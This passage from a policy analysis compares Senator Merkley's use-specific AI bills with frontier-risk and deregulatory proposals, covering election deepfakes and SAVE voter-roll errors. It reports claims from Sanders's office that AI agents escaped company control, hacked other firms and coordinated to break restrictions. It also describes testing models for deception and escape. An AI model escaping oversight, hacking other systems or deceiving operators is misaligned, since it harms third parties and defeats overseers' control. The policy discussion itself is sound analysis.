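Courts have ruled against several state laws since that letter. In August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down two California laws. The first, AB 2655, required platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). The second, AB 2839, covered deceptive media about candidates, election officials and voting equipment (*Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025). In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii rejected Hawaii's law (*Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

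In September 2026 a federal judge stopped Montana from enforcing its AI campaign ad law against a former legislator and a political committee (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, 2026). Minnesota's political deepfake ban survived one request to block it, but only because the legislator challenging it had waited 16 months (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). That decision does not show that the ban is constitutional.

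The reasoning in these cases helps Merkley more than the results do. The California court suggested that the state could limit its law to demonstrably false statements about "the time, date, place, or manner of voting". Merkley's first prohibition is similar but also requires intent. In Hawaii, the challengers themselves said the state could enforce an existing ban on knowingly spreading such lies. This is encouraging for the bill, but neither court ruled on a ban limited to voting procedures, so it might not survive a challenge.

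Merkley's ban on fakes of election officials is harder to defend because it does not define "harass". An official could call a savage parody harassment, and the threat of a lawsuit might discourage people from making one. The ban is still much narrower than California's, which covered depictions likely to undermine confidence in an election's outcome.

The California court also objected to giving broadcasters easier rules than other speakers. Merkley's news exemption is open to the same objection, and it protects very few people because a newsroom that airs a fake to expose it does not intend to stop anyone from voting. Congress could delete the exemption with little loss of protection.

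### Existing law and lies made without AI

Hawaii lost partly because it did not show that its existing laws were inadequate. Congress would face a similar question about Merkley's bill. Without any new AI election law, the Federal Communications Commission reached a $1 million settlement with Lingo Telecom, which had transmitted the Biden robocalls.

That settlement came after the primary and penalized a phone company. Merkley's bill would add modestly to existing law by letting the government seek an order against the sender during the campaign.

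Leaving out lies made without AI is harder to justify. A recorded human voice can reach just as many phones, though supporters say AI lets people spread old lies faster and on a larger scale. In the Hawaii case, the challengers' expert argued that written misinformation can also be convincing, memorable and quick to spread. Congress could remove the AI requirement and ban knowingly false statements about voting procedures, however people make them. That would also address the complaint that the bill singles out one technology.

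### Which records a state could use

The part on voter rolls began as a response to activists who use programs such as EagleAI and VoteRef to challenge the eligibility of large numbers of registered voters. According to voting rights groups cited by Biometric Update, these tools rely on scraped public records, commercial data and outdated lists, and often match names badly. A voter could be challenged because someone with the same name moved away.

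Under both versions of the bill, a state could remove a voter or act on a challenge only if the evidence came from a government body's official work and the attorney general had approved it as a source. The attorney general could approve only data that is updated at least monthly and was obtained without illegal hacking. The data would also need enough detail to identify a person, such as a full name with a driver's license number. These limits would not affect removals for death, criminal conviction or mental incapacity, removals at the voter's request, or the usual checks for changes of address.

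The bill joins the two requirements with "and". Some noncitizens end up on the rolls through a clerk's mistake, after correctly marking on the form that they are not citizens. Read literally, the bill would stop a state from removing them until the attorney general had approved the state's own registration forms as a source. If the sponsors meant the requirements as alternatives, they should have written "or".

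The 2026 version adds a flat ban on comparing federal data about a person with state or local data to judge eligibility for federal elections. Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation could sue for a court order but not for damages, although Democracy Docket reported that voters could seek damages. This right to sue does not cover the media ban, so a voter who receives a fake robocall could not sue under the bill.

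### SAVE's errors

The new ban mainly targets Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a DHS system for checking immigrants' eligibility for benefits. States have been able to use it to check individual voters since 2012, according to Protect Democracy's *The SAVE tool, explained*. In 2025, on Trump's orders, DHS added Social Security data and let states check whole voter rolls at once.

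The Texas Tribune and ProPublica investigated the results in February 2026. SAVE first checks a voter's citizenship in Social Security records, and if these do not show that the voter is a citizen, DHS searches other databases. Immigrants often get a Social Security number well before they become citizens, and SAVE can miss the change. DHS's own files hold some of the best records, but searching them requires an immigration number that states do not collect when people register to vote.

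In Texas, SAVE flagged 2,724 possible noncitizens among more than 18 million voters. In the 97 counties that had tried to check and shared their data, more than 5% of those flagged turned out to be citizens. The true share is probably higher, because some citizens may not have answered the letters asking for proof of citizenship.

Denton County shows how uncertain the figure is. Of 84 people flagged there, 12 proved that they were citizens and 14 had said on their forms that they were not. The other 58 cases were unresolved, so citizens could make up anywhere from 14% to 83% of those flagged.

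Missouri's first results were worse. After DHS improved its data, St. Louis County's list fell from 691 people to 133. The state had already told counties to temporarily block flagged voters from voting before anyone had confirmed the results. The added data should have reduced mistaken flags, so Missouri's first list is a poor guide to how SAVE performs now.

The Washington Times (2026) reported that SAVE's accuracy had fallen from 99% to 98%. Those figures measure how often employees got the right answer in manual checks, so they do not show how many of the voters flagged in a bulk search are citizens.

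In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that the overhaul of SAVE broke the law. On September 25, the Supreme Court let DHS use it again while the case continues, as Knutson (2026) reported in *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges*. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that burdening even a few lawful voters outweighed any harm to the government from waiting. Merkley's bill would ban the matching, whatever the courts decide about current law.

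### Relying on the attorney general

Merkley and Padilla accuse the Trump administration of attacking voting rights, yet their bill would give that administration's attorney general the power to enforce the media ban and to decide which data states could use to remove voters. If the attorney general declined to sue, the ban would have no effect.

SAVE can search by Social Security number, so its data might meet the bill's matching standard. Under the 2024 version, an attorney general could perhaps have approved SAVE as a source. The 2026 ban on federal matching closes most of that loophole, but it applies only when the federal government makes the comparison, so DHS could still try giving its data to a state to match itself.

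Letting more people sue would reduce this dependence, but California's law let anyone who received a deceptive item sue, and the court counted that against the law. A safer change would be to give the right to sue only to impersonated officials and the state's chief election officer.

### The case for data matching

DHS has a reasonable argument for using federal records, because states generally ask people to swear that they are citizens when they register but do not require proof. According to DHS's *Alien Voter Registration Summary* (2026), 25 states had checked more than 68 million registrations by June 22, 2026, and found over 28,000 noncitizens and over 400,000 dead people. The reported noncitizens make up about one in 2,400 registrations. If 5% of those 28,000 people were citizens, as in the Texas counties, SAVE would have wrongly flagged 1,400 eligible voters.

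State records can supply some of the same information. Texas driver's license records showed that 11 of the 97 people flagged in Travis County had already proved their citizenship. But state data can also be wrong. In 2019, Texas abandoned a search for noncitizens that had wrongly flagged thousands of citizens.

The bill's complete ban goes further than the evidence against SAVE supports. It would end checks on individual voters as well as bulk searches, and stop the federal government from using its own data to find dead registrants. The ban would also take effect before GAO finished its study, due within 180 days, of how often these checks remove eligible voters.

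Much of the harm comes from what states do with a match. Brian Broderick, who leads the DHS division responsible for SAVE, says states must decide whether a flagged person stays on the rolls. Some states give voters only a month to prove their eligibility, and others suspend them immediately, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A narrower bill could let states investigate a federal match but require them to check their own records and give the voter time to respond before suspending anyone.

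## How his approach compares with others in the Senate

Each of Merkley's bills forbids or sets conditions on a specific use of AI by a person or agency. Many of his colleagues take other approaches. Senators who take a frontier-risk approach want rules for the most capable AI models because those models might cause catastrophic harm. Senators who take an innovation-first approach favor light federal rules and limits on state rules so that AI develops quickly.

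| | Merkley's bills | Frontier-risk proposals | Innovation-first proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do they regulate? | Particular uses | The most capable models | Little that is new; they relax existing rules |
| Who must comply? | Mostly government agencies, plus people who spread certain election lies | Companies that develop those models | States, which would have to stop enforcing many AI laws |
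| When does the rule act? | When someone uses the AI | Before release, and sometimes during development | Mostly after release, under general law |
| Who enforces it? | The attorney general, or people who sue, in some bills | The Energy Department, a new agency or an enforcer not yet chosen | Existing federal regulators |
| What happens to state law? | Little, apart from limits on voter purges | The Hawley-Blumenthal text and the Sanders-Casar summary do not address it | Federal law would block much of it |

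Merkley's bills ask very little of AI companies. None of the four puts a duty on a company for building or releasing a model.

### Testing or banning the most capable models

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. It covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Running that many operations would take about 116 days on 10,000 chips that each did a quadrillion a second.

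The developer of such a system would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over its code, training data and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Testers would attack the model's safeguards like a skilled adversary and collect data on how likely it was to deceive its operators or escape their control. A company that refused to take part could not release the system and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation.

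The bill sets no standard that a model must meet, so a company could take part, receive a report that its model deceives people, and release the model anyway. The department would use what it learned to recommend a permanent system to Congress within 360 days, possibly including licenses. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill is therefore a fairly cautious way to gather evidence for later rules, despite its fines.

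Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a much stricter bill in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would halt advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

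In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Senator Sanders's office cited incidents from that summer. It said OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. It also said that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found their own way onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

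Those incidents make a pause easier to defend, but the Sanders-Casar definition of superintelligence is a problem. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's definition requires that the AI be able to pursue broad goals over long periods and potentially modify itself to evade control. The main test in the Sanders-Casar summary has neither condition, so a prosecutor could argue that models already on sale are illegal.

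Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, took a middle position in October. Her framework, which Roll Call described in *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), has six points but no bill text. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory, would write safety standards for frontier models. The government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards. Developers would also have to disclose risks and report safety incidents.

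A committee aide told Roll Call that government experts might be best at testing whether a model can help design a biological weapon, while outside testers could check whether agents deceive their operators. Cantwell has not decided how to enforce any of this, though the aide mentioned civil and criminal penalties. Her position has hardened since earlier in 2026, when she cosponsored a Republican bill for voluntary testing standards.

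If a model escaped from a company's test environment and broke into another firm's servers, none of Merkley's bills would apply. Cantwell's framework would require a report of the incident, and NIST's standards would cover escapes of this kind. Merkley's 2026 bill would forbid an immigration agent from running a face search on a photograph of a protester. The frontier-risk proposals probably would not, because face-matching software needs far less computing power and general ability than the models they cover.

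### Cruz's case for lighter rules

Ted Cruz has had more influence over AI bills than any of these senators. About 37% of the Senate's AI bills in this Congress have fallen under his Commerce Committee, according to Lawfare, which calls deregulation his priority.

In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz published an AI policy framework with five pillars. They include innovation, free speech and an end to a "patchwork" of AI rules, according to *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, a favorable account from the R Street Institute, a think tank. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, Cruz says he wants a "light-touch" strategy that makes it easier to deploy safe AI in the United States while guarding against new risks.

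He introduced the SANDBOX Act with the framework. A company that builds or uses AI could ask for a two-year exemption from a federal regulation that hinders it, or for a change to the regulation, as the CHRO Association explains in *SANDBOX Act Proposed to Advance AI Innovation*. The argument for this is that agencies wrote many rules before modern AI existed, and some may block a product without making anyone safer. A temporary exemption would let regulators find out which rules do this. The risk is that people who use the product lose a protection during the exemption.

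Cruz and Merkley are less opposed than this suggests. Cruz joined Merkley in asking for the audit of TSA's face scans. A senator who dislikes regulation of business can still support limits on a government agency, but that support was harder to keep up once an industry objected to the airport bill.

### The attempts to block state AI laws

Cruz's framework could also lead to preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, as Roll Call noted in *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). Congress had already fought over preemption that summer, after the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate by a simple majority but excludes provisions that do not affect the budget.

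Supporters said that companies could not work under fifty sets of rules. The Senate Commerce Committee collected their statements in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support for Commerce Committee's AI*, including one from the National Association of Manufacturers, which feared that a patchwork of state rules "could stifle innovation". Digital Liberty's *Senator Cruz Leads on AI* adds the constitutional argument that AI is interstate commerce, which Congress should regulate, because a model built in one state will be used in all of them.

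That argument is reasonable against fifty different rules on how to build a model, but weaker against laws on how people use one. A Senate Commerce Committee memo on the moratorium warned that states would have been unable to enforce laws on sexual deepfakes and AI election advertising, or even policies on their own governments' use of AI. The House provision also included no federal rules to replace the state laws it would have blocked.

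In the Senate, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, offered a compromise on the moratorium. Cantwell objected that it would let the commerce secretary force states to accept the deal or lose federal broadband money. She called it "Section 230 on steroids", after the law that shields websites from liability for what users post. The Senate Commerce Committee published her statement with one from Markey, who called the compromise "a wolf in sheep's clothing". Blackburn then joined Markey and Cantwell in leading an amendment to remove the moratorium. The amendment passed 99 to 1 in July 2025, according to *Senator Markey Statement on Trump Executive Order to Prohibit States from Regulating*.

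The question was less settled than the margin made it look. By November, Markey and Warren were urging colleagues to oppose any NDAA that contained a moratorium. Congress left the moratorium out, but in December President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, a 2026 statement by state lawmakers.

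Later proposals offered federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would preempt those laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

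By September, senators were discussing a draft bill that would impose a "duty of care" on AI developers. It would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The draft therefore combined the main demands of the frontier-risk and innovation-first camps. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found that month that lawmakers still agreed on very little.

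### A speech under the wrong name

The Congressional Record for June 3, 2025 seems to show Merkley taking a leading part in this fight. It prints a long speech against the moratorium under his name and the heading *AI Civil Rights Act*, and in it the speaker says he "authored" that act.

Merkley did not write the act, which Markey leads with Cory Booker and Elizabeth Warren, according to Government Executive's *Democrats bring back AI civil rights bill* (2025). On the day of the speech, Markey's office issued a press release, *Markey Blasts Republican Efforts to Ban State AI Regulation for the Next* (2025), which says he spoke on the Senate floor against the moratorium. Its excerpt from his prepared remarks matches the Record almost word for word in several places, including a line about Republicans choosing a sledgehammer over a scalpel. In both texts, the speaker promises to raise a point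 of order.

The speech is Markey's, and the Record almost certainly misattributes it to Merkley. Congressional Digest repeated the mistake when it reprinted the speech in November 2025, so other writers may have copied the error from there.

Without that speech, there is little evidence of what Merkley thinks about preemption. A vote of 99 to 1 reveals almost nothing about any one senator. In December 2025 Markey introduced the *States' Right to Regulate AI Act* to stop the administration from carrying out Trump's order. Quiver Quantitative's page for the bill listed ten cosponsors as of March 2026, including Wyden but not Merkley, though a senator can support a bill without cosponsoring it.

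Like Merkley's bills, the AI Civil Rights Act regulates how AI is used, but it applies to companies that use algorithms to make decisions about jobs, housing, health care or banking. They would have to test those algorithms before and after deployment. Merkley could extend his approach to private companies in the same way without taking up frontier-risk regulation.

### An FDA for AI

In September 2026 Merkley moved closer to the frontier-risk camp. He said experts at a recent briefing had recommended a regulator similar to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). "You need the equivalent of FDA controlling new drugs," he said on September 16, as Merison (2026) reported in *Sen. Jeff Merkley calls for FDA-style federal oversight of AI safety*. He was relaying their advice but seemed to agree with it. No bill from him to create such an agency had appeared by early December.

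The comparison with the FDA implies a stronger power than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill provides. A drug company must show the FDA that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and the agency can refuse to approve it. A similar AI regulator would need standards for a model to meet and the authority to keep it off the market. The agency in the Sanders-Casar proposal comes closest to this.

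The FDA approves a drug for stated uses and can judge whether its risks are acceptable for treating a particular disease. But a general-purpose AI model has no single use, and its developer may not know what customers will do with it. An AI regulator would probably have to test for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and leave most uses to other laws.

For that reason, the proposal supplements Merkley's approach. Even if a regulator found a face-recognition system accurate and secure, ICE could still use it on people at a protest. His bans address that use but not models that are dangerous before anyone chooses a use for them, which a licensing agency could address.

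Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, objects to a regulator that the White House controls and prefers independent standard-setting and auditing. He was writing about AI agencies in general, but his objection would also apply to a close copy of the FDA, because the president appoints the FDA's commissioner.

### Dangerous models that the bans leave alone

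On the day Merkley spoke about the FDA, 20 organizations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate's leaders. Their letter, which ARI (2026) published, describes advanced AI as a catastrophic risk and plausibly a threat to human existence. ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that also signed. The groups set out a minimum for any federal framework:

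- The government, and not the companies, must set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluation of advanced models must be mandatory.
- Federal rules must be a floor, leaving states free to go further.

Merkley's bills meet neither of the first two demands. They are compatible with the last, because none of them stops states from regulating AI companies. The letter does not mention Merkley, and it concerns a general framework, which none of his bills is presented as. But passing all four of his bills would do nothing about the danger the letter describes.

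The other proposals also fall short of the groups' demands. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require testing without setting a standard, and the September draft would override state law. Cantwell's framework comes closest on standards and audits, but without bill text nobody can tell how well it would work.

Defenders of bans on particular uses can reply that present harms are concrete and that courts know how to deal with them. A judge can decide whether TSA scanned a passenger without consent much more easily than whether a model "behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity", which is part of the Hawley-Blumenthal definition of losing control. The ACLU (2025) made a related argument when it asked senators to remove the moratorium, pointing to state protections against AI discrimination in housing, credit and jobs.

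This reply was stronger before the summer of 2026. If companies have already lost control of AI agents that then hacked other firms, frontier AI is also causing harm now. The argument also overstates how enforceable Merkley's bills are, because neither the airport bill nor the ban on election deepfakes lets people who are harmed sue.

### The burden on useful technology

Supporters of an innovation-first approach object that rules slow down products that help people. Cruz and his allies have aimed this objection mostly at state laws and rules for AI developers. The statements and articles described above do not apply it to Merkley's bills, but the travel industry did when it said his airport bill would lengthen lines.

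Most of his proposals appear to place little burden on AI companies. S. 1394 would not have affected any civilian product, and the election bill places no obligations on a company when someone uses its software to deceive voters. Any of the frontier-risk proposals would require far more work from developers.

The objection is stronger against his complete bans. Under the ICE bill, face recognition would stay illegal for immigration agents however accurate it became. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill adapts more easily, since it requires yearly updates to its plan for permanent rules and expires after seven years. Merkley could similarly require Congress to review a ban after a fixed period, though agencies might then wait for the ban to lapse.

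### Who in the Senate would handle AI

After winning majorities in both chambers in November, Democrats began arguing about how to organize their work on AI. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had already called for a bipartisan Senate select committee devoted to AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). On November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado took up the idea in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to be majority leader.

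Senator Hickenlooper wrote in a letter that the Senate was acting too slowly on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He asked for independent evaluation of AI models and protection against cyberattacks and biological threats. He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people directing the work. He proposed a select committee on AI to complement the existing committees. The next day, the Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) that Democrats were still debating the fastest way to set limits.

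Van Hollen responded on November 23 with a different plan, which called for a bipartisan joint committee of House and Senate members and more oversight by existing committees, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*. He also wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create. Van Hollen cosponsors Merkley's airport bill, but the priorities Giella lists for his AI plan do not include face scanning.

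A new committee could help with bills that fall under several existing committees, but it could also delay them if senators spent months arguing over who was in charge. Its usefulness to Merkley would depend largely on which topics it was assigned. Hickenlooper's letter focuses on catastrophic risk, jobs and energy, and does not mention face scanning or election deception. Ruben Gallego of Arizona, who also asked for a select committee, wants it to examine privacy, civil rights and elections as well, according to *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. Merkley's bills on airports, immigration enforcement and voting would fit much more easily into the committee Gallego proposes.
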